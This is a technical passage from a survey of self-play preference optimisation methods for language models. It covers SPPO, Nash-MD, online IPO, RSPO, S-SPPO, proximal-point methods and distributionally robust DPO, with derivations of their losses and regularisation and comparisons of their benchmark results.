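### SPPO as IPO with a second penalty

To compare SPPO with the earlier losses, Wu and colleagues consider one pair with a hard label, which treats the chosen response's win rate as 1 and the rejected response's as 0. The loss is then

L = (u_w − η/2)² + (u_l + η/2)²

Since u_w = ½(u_w + u_l) + ½h and u_l = ½(u_w + u_l) − ½h, expanding the squares gives

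L = ½(h − η)² + ½(u_w + u_l)²

The first term is half an IPO loss with a target margin of η. The second penalises movement of the two log-ratios up or down together, which DPO and IPO do not penalise. For example, at η = 2.94, the first term is zero for both policies P and Q from the DPO section, but the second is 1.4 for P and 13.8 for Q.

SPPO is designed to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one separately, so it should resist likelihood displacement. Wu and colleagues consider this separate treatment its main advantage over IPO when each prompt has only one pair. The penalty does not control how the policy divides the remaining probability among unlabelled responses.

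The targets are smaller with estimated win rates. If K = 2 and one response certainly beats the other, counting each response's tie with itself gives win rates of ¾ and ¼ and a target margin of η/2. This margin equals IPO's usual target at τ = 1/η and is half the value in the hard-label formula.

### What a step size of 1,000 does

The experiments used η = 1,000, equivalent to a β of 0.001. At a win rate of 0.8, the target log-ratio is 1,000 × 0.3 = 300 nats. The 200-token response in the example above can gain at most 45 nats before its probability reaches 1. Winning responses cannot meet targets this large, so training ends long before the loss reaches its minimum.

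The second penalty is also weak at this η. The upward push on the chosen response is proportional to η/2 − u_w, and the downward push on the rejected one to η/2 + u_l. If both responses have lost 10 nats of log-probability, then at η = 20 the push on the rejected response is zero and the push on the chosen one is double its initial value. At η = 1,000, the upward push is only 4 per cent stronger than the downward one. The loss therefore applies an almost constant push to each response over the log-ratios that training can realistically reach, scaled by how far the response's win rate is from one half.

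The learning rate and the stopping time therefore provide much of the restraint on the model. Wu and colleagues set a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and scheduled 18 passes through the data, but carried the model from the end of the first pass into the next round. The learning rate was due to rise for the first tenth of the schedule, or 1.8 passes, so it had not yet reached its peak when the first pass ended. SPPO's quality declines in longer runs, and later methods counter this by penalising distance from the original reference model.

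### The 2024 experiments

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds, each on a different third of UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts. The policy generated five responses per prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them, and training used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. PairRM scores pairs directly, so its preferences can contain cycles. They ran iterated DPO and IPO in the same way, changing the loss and tuning each method by its win rate under PairRM.

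The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4-Turbo's responses, with a judge based on the same model. Length is in characters.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 17.1 | 14.7 | 1,676 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.8 | 20.4 | 1,723 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.2 | 24.5 | 2,028 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.3 | 23.4 | 2,189 |
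| IPO, round 1 | 23.8 | 20.8 | 1,693 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.1 | 23.4 | 2,660 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 2,760 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.8 | 23.5 | 1,855 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 2,019 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.5 | 31.0 | 2,163 |

After one round, SPPO, IPO and DPO were within about a point of each other on length-controlled win rate. SPPO kept improving in later rounds, while IPO declined and DPO fell in the last round. Over the three rounds, SPPO's responses grew 29 per cent longer and IPO's grew 65 per cent longer. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.9 to 38.8 per cent with little change in response length.

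SPPO's lead over DPO depends on which DPO model it is compared with. Snorkel had earlier trained the same Mistral model with three rounds of iterated DPO and PairRM. That model scored 26.4 per cent, although its responses averaged 2,736 characters. This was four points above Wu and colleagues' own DPO run and two below SPPO. With 805 prompts, a two-point gap is close to sampling error. On Arena-Hard, SPPO scored 23.3 and Snorkel's model 20.7.

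When PairRM is the judge, the later rounds of all three methods beat the earlier ones, and IPO beats SPPO in the last round. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias towards long responses. IPO's result looks like over-optimisation, because its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell over the same rounds. The result also shows a limitation of the game, since PairRM's preferences define the equilibrium that SPPO is designed to find, and IPO's final policy was better than SPPO's by those preferences.

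On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, SPPO raised Mistral's average from 65.7 to 66.8 by the second round, but the average fell to 66.4 in the third. TruthfulQA improved over the three rounds, from 66.9 to 70.0, while WinoGrande and MMLU fell by about a point each. DPO and IPO ended below the original model, at 64.5 and 64.7. The largest loss was DPO's on GSM8K, from 41.9 to 32.3. SPPO raised Llama-3's average in every round, from 68.4 to 70.3.

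Wu and colleagues also estimated win rates from only the two selected responses instead of all five. The final length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval barely changed, at 28.3 per cent, and the responses were shorter. More precise win-rate estimates therefore do not seem to explain SPPO's results. These experiments also do not show that handling cyclic preferences helped, because AlpacaEval scores each model against one fixed opponent.

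### Overconfident judges and S-SPPO

SPPO treats estimated win rates as accurate targets, so it depends on how well the judge's probabilities reflect real differences between responses. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that PairRM often gave one response a near-certain win even when both had almost the same meaning. In such cases, SPPO trains the model to push the two responses' log-probabilities hundreds of nats apart.

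Their remedy shrinks each target according to the similarity S of the two responses, which a separate encoder measures on a scale from 0 to 1:

calibrated win rate = ½ + (1 − S) × (win rate − ½)

If the win rate is 0.9 and S is 0.95, the calibrated win rate is 0.52, and at η = 1,000 the target falls from 400 nats to 20. In effect, each pair has its own step size, η(1 − S), so similar responses get stronger regularisation. Razin and colleagues found that similar pairs cause likelihood displacement, which is another reason to expect this to help, although they measured similarity inside the model being trained.

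S-SPPO also adds a term that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two responses. Chen and colleagues prove that shrinking the win rates still leaves a valid two-player game, because S doesn't depend on the order of the two responses. The 1/√T guarantee then applies to the equilibrium of the adjusted game, which may differ from that of the original game.

With the same judge as in the table above, S-SPPO raised the final length-controlled win rate from 28.5 to 30.8 per cent on Mistral and from 38.8 to 41.0 on Llama-3. Its responses were also 8 and 11 per cent longer, respectively. An ablation on Llama-3 tested the two parts separately, using a newer version of the judge. SPPO scored 44.8 per cent under this judge. Adjusting the win rates alone gave 46.2 per cent, the representation term alone 45.2, and both together 47.5.

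The evidence that standard SPPO is unstable over three rounds is weak. Chen and colleagues describe a "severe performance collapse" on Llama-3, but SPPO's Arena-Hard score fell only from 31.0 to 29.8, which is within sampling error for 500 prompts, and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.93 out of 10. S-SPPO rose steadily, from 30.0 to 31.5 on Arena-Hard and from 8.03 to 8.22 on MT-Bench, which favours it over SPPO.

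### How much the cycles matter

A more direct test of the case for cyclic preferences is to keep SPPO and change the preference model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, split the log-odds of a preference into an ordinary reward difference and a cyclic part:

s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + vᵀWv'

Here v and v' are vectors that the model computes for the two responses. The matrix W changes sign when transposed, so swapping the responses reverses the sign of the cyclic term. An earlier model used only such a term. At any fixed vector size, that model provably cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. The reward term in the hybrid model solves this problem.

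On RewardBench 2, which tests how well models pick the best of several responses, the hybrid built on Llama-3.1-8B was 70.95 per cent accurate, against 70.10 for Bradley-Terry and 70.08 for the better of two cyclic-only versions. With Gemma-2B, the hybrid scored 57.6, Bradley-Terry 55.9 and the better cyclic-only version 56.4. Policies trained by SPPO on the Gemma-based preference models scored 42.1 per cent on Arena-Hard with the cyclic-only model and 40.9 with Bradley-Terry. Allowing for cycles therefore seems to help a little on these benchmarks, but a plain reward already captures most of what they measure.

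Huang, Li and colleagues gained more by changing the preference model between rounds. In round t, their dynamic version of SPPO multiplies the reward part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The first round doubles the reward part and ignores cycles, and by the third round the weights are 1.58 and 0.42. They prove that the average policy still approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, provided that the preference model settles quickly enough. The method reached 46.8 per cent on Arena-Hard. With the larger Gemma-2-9B as the policy, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 52.2 per cent, against 48.8 for SPPO with a Bradley-Terry model and 38.4 before training. But the reward part had extra weight in all three rounds, so much of the gain may come from stronger ordinary preferences rather than better treatment of cycles.

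## Reference penalties and proximal terms in self-play

SPPO measures each round's log-ratios against the previous round's policy. This gives it a proximal term, which penalises distance from that policy, but no reference penalty, which would penalise distance from the original model in every round. The two are easy to confuse because researchers call both "KL regularisation", and papers on iterated methods often call the previous round's policy the "reference". *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* classes SPPO as the special case of game-based training in which the reference penalty has zero weight.

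A proximal term affects the path of training but not where it ends. Once the policy stops changing, its distance from the previous policy is zero, and so is the term's gradient. A reference penalty still acts on the policy at that point, so it changes where training ends.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the reference model gives response A one per cent of the time. Annotators prefer A to any other response 90 per cent of the time and are indifferent between the others. A's win rate is then 0.4 higher than any other response's, whatever the opponent. With exact SPPO updates at η = 2.5, each round multiplies A's odds by e.

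Each round moves the policy at most 0.13 nats from the previous round's policy, and the ten steps sum to 0.49 nats. Yet after ten rounds A has a probability of 99.6 per cent, and the policy is 4.56 nats from the original model. KL divergences do not add up as distances do. Gao and colleagues assume that the square roots of KL divergences add, which gives a much closer estimate of 3.9 nats.

Log-ratios add up exactly across rounds. In this example, ten rounds at η = 2.5 produce the same policy as one round at η = 25, so the effective regularisation strength falls from 0.4 to 0.04. This is harmless if people really prefer A. If the preference comes from a flaw in the judge, such as a bias towards long responses, the policy ends up putting almost all its probability on the response that the flaw favours.

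### The regularised game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, put the reference penalty into the game itself. A policy π playing against π' receives

P_τ(π beats π') = P(π beats π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

Each player pays τ times its own distance from the reference model and receives what its opponent pays, so the two payoffs still add up to one. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

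π_eq(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π_eq)/τ) / Z(x)

This is IPO's optimum with the equilibrium policy as its own opponent. As in IPO, the margin between any two responses is at most 1/τ.

The equilibrium policy's total drift from the reference model is also limited. The reference model has no KL penalty, and the equilibrium policy must at least tie with it after subtracting its own penalty, so P(π_eq beats π_ref) − τ · KL(π_eq ‖ π_ref) is at least ½. Since a win rate cannot exceed 1, the KL divergence is at most 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 this is 5 nats, however many rounds it takes to reach the equilibrium. In the example above, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives A 36 per cent of the time and is 0.99 nats from the reference model.

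The penalty is useful if the preference model is most accurate on responses like the reference model's, or if the reference model is known to be safe. Munos and colleagues also argue that preference models suffer less from distribution shift than reward models. The share of people who prefer one given response to another doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, whereas the best-fitting reward does. In principle, developers could therefore keep one preference model through every round and add data to it. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained on limited data will still be less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

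### Nash-MD

To find this equilibrium, Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a family of algorithms that improve a policy in steps while penalising the size of each step. Every round first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference model:

π_mix(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y|x)^(ητ)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to add up to one. The next policy is

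π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_mix(y|x) · exp(η · P(y beats π_mix)) / Z(x)

This is SPPO's exact update with the mixture in place of the current policy, both as the starting point and as the opponent. If u_t is the policy's log-ratio to the original reference model, then, up to a constant for each prompt,

u_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) · u_t(y) + η · P(y beats π_mix)

Each round thus removes a fraction ητ of the accumulated drift. The table applies both updates to the earlier example, with η = 2.5 and τ = 0.1. KL is the distance from the original model, measured in nats.

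| Round | A's probability, SPPO update | KL | A's probability, Nash-MD | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 4.56 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Limit | 1 | 4.61 | 0.36 | 0.99 |

The penalty also changes which policy a convergence guarantee covers. SPPO's guarantee covers only the average policy, and using that average means storing the model from every round. Nash-MD has last-iterate convergence, meaning that the newest policy approaches the equilibrium. In the even cycle from the previous section, with a reference model that gives all three responses equally often, the exact SPPO update at η = 1 moves a policy that is close to the equilibrium further away, increasing the distance in log-ratios by about 0.5 per cent a round, while Nash-MD at τ = 0.1 reduces that distance by about 10 per cent a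 round.

The general theorem states that

KL(π_eq ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_eq ‖ π_t) + 2η²

If η shrinks suitably over time, the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At τ = 0.1, this guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 nats after about 8,000 rounds. The bound does not depend on the smallest probability in the reference model, unlike the bound for a similar method that plays against the current policy. This is useful for language models, where the smallest probabilities are extremely low. But the theorem assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately, which is not true of any language model.

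For language models, Munos and colleagues use a policy-gradient version with a fixed mixing weight. They cannot sample whole responses from the geometric mixture, so they mix the two models' next-token probabilities at each step, which gives a somewhat different distribution. They tested weights from 0, where the policy plays against itself, to 1, where it plays only against the supervised model. The table shows how often each policy's summaries beat those of an RLHF policy, with PaLM 2 as the judge.

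| Weight on the reference model | Win rate against RLHF (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9 |
| 0.125 | 59.8 |
| 0.25 | 51.9 |
| 0.375 | 56.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.1 |
| 0.625 | 43.6 |
| 0.75 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 14.8 |

Mixing helped in small amounts but did harm in large ones. A policy that plays only against the supervised model soon beats it almost every time (94 per cent here) and probably learns little more. The dip at 0.25 suggests the differences between the small mixing weights are partly noise. The researchers did not tune each method separately, and they present the experiment as an illustration rather than proof that Nash-MD is better.

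### Online IPO and IPO-MD

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that IPO solves the same regularised game if the data come from the current policy. In online IPO, the policy generates both responses in each pair, a preference model labels them, and training minimises the usual IPO loss. Offline IPO's optimum depends on win rates against µ, the distribution behind the dataset. When the policy supplies its own opponents, µ becomes π, and the gradient is zero only if

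π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π)/τ) / Z(x)

This is the equilibrium condition of the regularised game.

The two methods match at every step of training as well as at the end. Averaged over pairs of fresh samples, the direction in which online IPO moves the policy is proportional to

E[∇ log π(y|x) · (P(y beats π) − ½ − τ · u(y))]

where u is the log-ratio to the reference model. This is also the gradient of a player's payoff in the regularised game when its opponent is a copy of itself. The term with u is the gradient of the KL penalty. On a fixed dataset, IPO restrains only the margins on labelled pairs, but with fresh samples the same squared error becomes a real KL penalty on what the policy produces.

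DPO does not share this property. With only two possible responses, online DPO and online IPO have the same solution only if annotators are evenly split. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO.

IPO-MD combines online IPO with Nash-MD's sampling, so both responses in each pair come from a geometric mixture with a fixed weight m on the reference model. This changes the solution slightly, making the mixture, rather than the policy, the equilibrium of a regularised game with penalty τ/(1 − m). At τ = 0.1 and m = 0.25, for example, that penalty is 0.133. The trained policy is the best response to the mixture and lies further from the reference model than the mixture does.

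In the experiments, a 770-million-parameter policy summarised news articles, a 3-billion-parameter preference model labelled pairs of summaries, and PaLM 2 judged the results over three seeds. Online IPO beat IPO-MD in 51.5 per cent of comparisons, a margin well within the variation between seeds, so mixing in the reference model brought no measurable benefit. Online IPO also beat online DPO in 60.8 per cent of comparisons and the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD in 62.1 per cent. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning in 79.1 per cent, but this result is less informative because the researchers chose the best checkpoint of every other method by its performance against that reinforcement-learning policy.

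### An early test with self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no preference labels. It takes a human-written answer as the chosen response and the previous policy's answer as the rejected one, and applies the DPO loss with the previous policy as the reference. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, added a KL penalty towards the base model, with weight α on the distance from the previous policy and 1 − α on the distance from the base model. Up to a constant, this weighted sum equals a single KL penalty towards a geometric mixture of the two models, so the method amounts to DPO with that mixture as the reference.

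They trained Gemma-2B for three rounds and reported results for α = 0.95, because values below 0.8 kept the policy too close to the base model to improve much. With α = 0.95, the base model has little influence in so few rounds. If every round adds one nat to a margin, three rounds give 2.85 nats instead of 3. The margin would level off at 20 nats, but only after dozens of rounds.

The results are modest. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the penalised models seemed to do better than standard SPIN in the humanities and in science and technology, and about the same in mathematics and coding. The source of the rejected responses made a clearer difference. The average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 46.7 to 47.6 over the three rounds when the rejected responses came from the two previous policies, but stayed at 46.6 to 46.7 when they came only from the last policy.

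### RSPO: a reference penalty added to SPPO

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, keep the SPPO loss unchanged and add a reference penalty:

L = (log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − η(P(y beats π_t) − ½))² + λ · R(π, π_ref)

The first term measures the policy's distance from the last round's policy, and the second measures its distance from the original model. R can be any of several divergences, whereas the mixture in Nash-MD works only for the reverse KL. Li and colleagues describe how INPO, another method from 2024, also adds a reverse KL penalty to a mirror-descent update. Tang and colleagues point out that INPO's loss compares pairs, so it can widen the margin between two responses without making the chosen one more likely. RSPO instead keeps SPPO's separate target for each response.

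No one can compute these divergences exactly for a language model, so Tang and colleagues average a simple quantity over the policy's own responses:

| Divergence | Quantity averaged | λ on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | (log(π/π_ref))² | 0.5 |
| Forward KL | π_ref/π | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | π/π_ref | 0.1 |

These averages don't equal the divergences, but if the samples are held fixed, their gradients point in the same direction as the divergences' gradients. For example, the average of π_ref/π over the policy's own samples is always 1, but its gradient with fixed samples equals that of the forward KL. The gradient of the squared log-ratio is twice that of the reverse KL, so λ = 0.5 gives the reverse KL a weight of 1.

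The two ratios can become very large, so the method clips them at 10 to keep training stable. If the clip applies to the ratio for a whole response, it takes effect at a log-ratio of only 2.3 nats, which averages about 0.01 nats per token for a 200-token response. Beyond that point, the estimate no longer follows the true divergence. The researchers also tried a second estimator for the forward KL, which samples responses from the reference model and needs no ratio.

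### Magnetic mirror descent and its conditions

The convergence proof relies on magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022. In each round, the next policy maximises

η · P(π beats π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_t) − ητ · R(π, π_ref)

The middle term is a proximal term, and the last one pulls the policy towards the reference model, which acts as a fixed "magnet". Under the theorem's conditions, the newest policy's distance from the equilibrium of the regularised game is multiplied by 1/(1 + ητ) each round. At η = τ = 0.1, the distance falls by about one per cent a round, so halving it takes 70 rounds.

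One condition is that the responses are sampled on-policy, meaning from a policy close to the one being updated. Tang and colleagues describe each round as a single optimiser update, which would meet this condition. But they follow SPPO's procedure, in which a round is a pass through 20,000 prompts, so the policy can move well away from the one that generated the responses.

The penalty must also be relatively strongly convex, meaning that it curves at least as sharply as negative entropy everywhere. For a response whose probability has changed by a factor of z, this requires a curvature of at least 1/z, which is exactly the curvature of the reverse KL. The forward KL has a curvature of 1/z², which is too little for responses that have gained probability. Tang and colleagues recognise this and combine the forward KL with the reverse KL, which restores the guarantee. The chi-squared divergence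 has a curvature of 1, which is too little for responses that have lost probability, although Tang and colleagues state that it meets the condition. Adding a KL term, as in χPO, would give it enough curvature.

Finally, the theorem requires η to be no larger than τ, and RSPO's experiments appear to have been far outside this range. With the reverse KL, if each response could reach its own target, its log-ratio to the reference model would settle at η(P − ½)/λ, so the effective τ is λ/η. If RSPO kept SPPO's η of 1,000, as its use of the default settings suggests, λ = 0.5 corresponds to a τ of 0.0005. A response with a win rate of 0.8 would then settle at a log-ratio of 600 nats, so the penalty would provide practically no restraint. The theorem shows the method is sound in principle, but it does not explain the results at these settings.

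### RSPO's results

The experiments followed SPPO's set-up. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B, in per cent.

| Penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| Chi-squared | 26.7 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Reverse KL | 25.5 | 32.3 | 34.2 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 23.2 | 27.9 | 35.4 |

In the first round, the previous policy and the reference model are the same, so a reverse KL penalty does little more than reduce SPPO's step size. Consistent with this, the scores are similar in the first round and diverge later, when the two models differ. Reverse KL worked best on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

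| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 38.8 | 2,066 |
| Reverse KL | 43.7 | 2,504 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 41.8 | 2,465 |
| Forward KL, λ = 0.01 | 36.8 | 1,998 |
| Forward KL, λ = 0.1 | 36.6 | 1,948 |

The forward KL slightly shortened responses and lowered the win rate, while the reverse KL increased both response length and win rate. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher win rate to the reverse KL's mode-seeking behaviour. On Gemma-2-2B the gain was small, from 50.5 to 51.8 per cent, and RSPO was behind SPPO in the first two rounds.

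The gains on Mistral and Llama are too large to be sampling error, but the comparison is biased towards RSPO because the researchers chose its divergence and λ separately for each base model and left SPPO at its default settings. The choice of λ affects the score. On Mistral, reducing the forward KL's λ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the combined method's score from 35.4 to 32.2.

It is also unclear whether the gains came from staying closer to the reference model. At η = 1,000, the penalty pushes on a response with a win rate of 0.8 and a log-ratio of 10 nats less than 2 per cent as strongly as the SPPO term does. Stronger reverse KL penalties also made responses longer, and so less like the original Mistral model's, which averaged 1,676 characters. Measuring KL from the reference model would settle the question, but the evaluation covers only win rates, length, diversity and reward-model scores.

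The diversity results suggest that the penalty preserves some of the original model's behaviour. Tang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured their overlap with self-BLEU, where a lower score means more variety. Over three rounds, the score rose slightly under SPPO, from 0.751 to 0.758, and fell under the reverse KL penalty, from 0.747 to 0.691. They point out that although reverse KL is mode-seeking, a reference model trained on diverse text has many modes, and staying near it can preserve several of them.

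### Does SPPO over-optimise?

Wu and colleagues called SPPO's gains over their three rounds consistent, in contrast to those of iterated DPO and IPO. Tang and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiment and continued to nine:

| Round | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 24.0 | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 29.8 | 2,051 |
| 5 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 2,301 |
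| 6 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.5 | 28.3 | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.9 | 28.3 | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5 | 28.6 | 3,402 |

The length-controlled win rate peaked in the third round, where Wu and colleagues had stopped, so the two accounts are compatible. The first declines were within sampling error, but by the eighth round the rate had fallen by more than six points. The raw win rate kept rising until the sixth round as responses grew longer, so a developer tracking only the raw rate would have stopped too late.

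Both teams working on the problem blame the preference model, but they propose different remedies. Chen and colleagues correct its overconfident judgements without adding a reference penalty. On Llama-3, their S-SPPO scored 47.5 per cent and RSPO scored 43.7, but the scores are not directly comparable because S-SPPO's comes from a newer version of the AlpacaEval judge, under which plain SPPO scored 44.8 rather than 38.8. Another option is to use a better preference model. On Llama-3, RSPO with the 0.4-billion-parameter PairRM did about as well as SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter preference model.

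A toy game in *RSPO* shows when a reference penalty can compensate for a flawed judge. The true equilibrium lies between the starting point and the equilibrium of the flawed preferences. Training without the penalty passes the true equilibrium and continues to the flawed one, while a well-chosen penalty stops it near the true one. If the reference model were on the same side of the true equilibrium as the flawed one, the penalty would not help in this way.

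### Proximal-point methods

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference penalty to limit drift from the original model and a proximal term to keep training stable.

Stability is a problem in self-play because the opponent changes along with the policy, so the best response shifts slightly after every step. A strong reference penalty keeps these shifts small. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the newest policy under online IPO converges if the penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy reacts to changes in its parameters. They do not know whether this condition is necessary or an artefact of the proof, but online IPO did not improve steadily in small experiments with weak penalties.

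Raising τ would satisfy the condition but would also change the equilibrium. The proximal-point method, which dates from 1970, avoids this. In round k, it adds a penalty to each player's objective, equal to τ/η times the player's distance from the last policy, π_k. The total penalty coefficient is then τ(1 + 1/η), or 11τ at η = 0.1. The combined penalty keeps the policy near a geometric mixture of π_ref and π_k, which makes each round's game easier to solve. As the policies converge over the rounds, the added penalty vanishes, leaving the equilibrium for the original τ. If every round's game is solved exactly, the KL divergence from that equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + η/2 per round, so a small η makes each game easier but requires more rounds.

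COMAL, an earlier method, also solves a series of KL-regularised games, but after each game it replaces the reference model with the latest solution. Its KL penalty is therefore a proximal term, and the method moves toward the equilibrium of the unregularised game.

The practical version, Nash Prox, keeps a slow-moving average of the policy's parameters and uses this averaged model in place of the previous policy, instead of training in separate rounds. The loss is IPO's squared error, with a weighted average of the log-ratios to the reference model and to the averaged model. In a synthetic game with cyclic preferences, over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox came closer to the equilibrium than online IPO, Nash-MD and online DPO, which diverged.

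The advantage was smaller on a language model. Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to judge the results. Nash Prox beat online IPO in 56.3 per cent of comparisons and online DPO in 53.4 per cent, each with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The first comparison measures fairly directly what the proximal term adds, since the two methods differ mainly in the averaged model. Nash-MD was too slow to include, at an estimated 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, mainly because sampling from the mixture takes so much compute.

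Online DPO, which is not designed to solve the game, also beat online IPO, winning 52.8 per cent of comparisons. In the 2024 summarisation experiments, online IPO had beaten online DPO by a wide margin. Aiming at the game's equilibrium therefore does not reliably produce responses that a separate judge prefers.

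## Training for changed prompts and changed annotators

A reference penalty does not prepare a policy for users who ask different questions or hold different preferences from the annotators. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) tries to do so by minimising the loss under the worst data distribution within a set distance of the training data:

min over π, max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ: E_Q[L]

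Here P is the distribution of the training data (prompts, response pairs and labels together), Q is a changed version of it, and L is the loss on one pair. D measures the distance between P and Q, and the radius ρ is the largest distance allowed. Setting ρ = 0 gives ordinary training. If the distribution of future users' data is within ρ of P, the average loss on that data cannot exceed the worst-case loss.

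*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the DPO loss, with D as the KL divergence in KLDPO and the Wasserstein distance in WDPO.

### Reweighting pairs within a KL radius

Suppose D is KL(Q ‖ P), and attach a price λ to it. For a given λ, an adversary choosing Q maximises

E_Q[L] − λ · KL(Q ‖ P)

This is the RLHF objective from the first section with new contents: the loss replaces the reward, the training data replace the reference model, and λ replaces β. The same closed form therefore applies, and the worst-case weight on pair i is

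Q(i) = P(i) · exp(L_i/λ) / Z

The maximum is λ log Z. Adding back λρ for the permitted distance and choosing the best λ gives the dual form:

max over Q: E_Q[L] = min over λ of { λρ + λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)] }

The search over all nearby distributions reduces to a search over one number, λ. A small radius corresponds to a large λ and nearly equal weights.

Take three equally common pairs, one that the policy ranks correctly, one on which it is undecided and one that it ranks wrongly:

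| βh | DPO loss | Ordinary weight | Worst-case weight, λ = 5 | Worst-case weight, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

The average loss is 0.98 with ordinary weights, 1.13 at λ = 5 and 1.68 at λ = 1. The weights in the last column lie 0.335 nats from equal weights, and the dual form gives 0.335 + 1.346 = 1.681, which matches the average loss at λ = 1. DPO's gradient already weights the third pair 7 times as heavily as the first, and the weights at λ = 1 raise that ratio to 55.

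This KL limits how far the data may change, whereas the KL penalty in earlier sections limits how far the policy may move. KLDPO adds nothing to DPO to keep the policy near its reference. Its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the margins of labelled pairs and keeps falling as all the margins grow.

In practice, Xu and colleagues use a fixed temperature τ in place of λ, so the effective radius changes with the losses. They tested values between 0.005 and 0.1. At τ = 0.05, the formula would put nearly all of the example's weight on the third pair.

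### Moving pairs within a Wasserstein radius

An adversary with a KL budget can only reweight pairs that the dataset already contains, because the KL divergence is infinite if the adversary's distribution gives any probability to a pair that has none under the data distribution. An adversary with a Wasserstein budget can also introduce new pairs. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare the Wasserstein distance to the effort of reshaping one pile of sand into another, which depends on how much sand moves and how far. The developer must choose how to measure distance between prompts or responses, and that choice determines which ones count as similar.

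Suppose the adversary shifts each data point z_i by a small vector δ_i, and the mean of the squared lengths may not exceed ρ². To first order, each loss rises by the inner product of δ_i with ∇_z L, the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. The most damaging shifts follow these gradients, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the largest possible rise in the average loss is ρ times their root-mean-square length. The worst-case loss is therefore approximately

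mean of L + ρ · √(mean of ‖∇_z L‖²)

WDPO minimises this sum. The penalty is small when slight changes to the input hardly affect the loss. Because text is discrete, the gradient is defined only for a continuous representation such as token embeddings, and a small change in that representation may not match a realistic change in what users ask. WDPO also needs a second gradient computation, which is why Xu and colleagues left it out of their largest experiment.

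Their theory covers policies whose scores are linear in fixed features. For both methods, they prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for n pairs, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap. The error is measured from the best robust policy, which may differ from the best policy for the actual users.

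### Tests of KLDPO and WDPO

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test, using GPT-2 and a classifier that scores text for emotions. They generated preference labels from a mixture of two scores, weighted 0.1 on anger and 0.9 on fear, and then evaluated the policies on other mixtures. DPO's performance fell sharply as the weight moved towards anger, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable and outperformed DPO.

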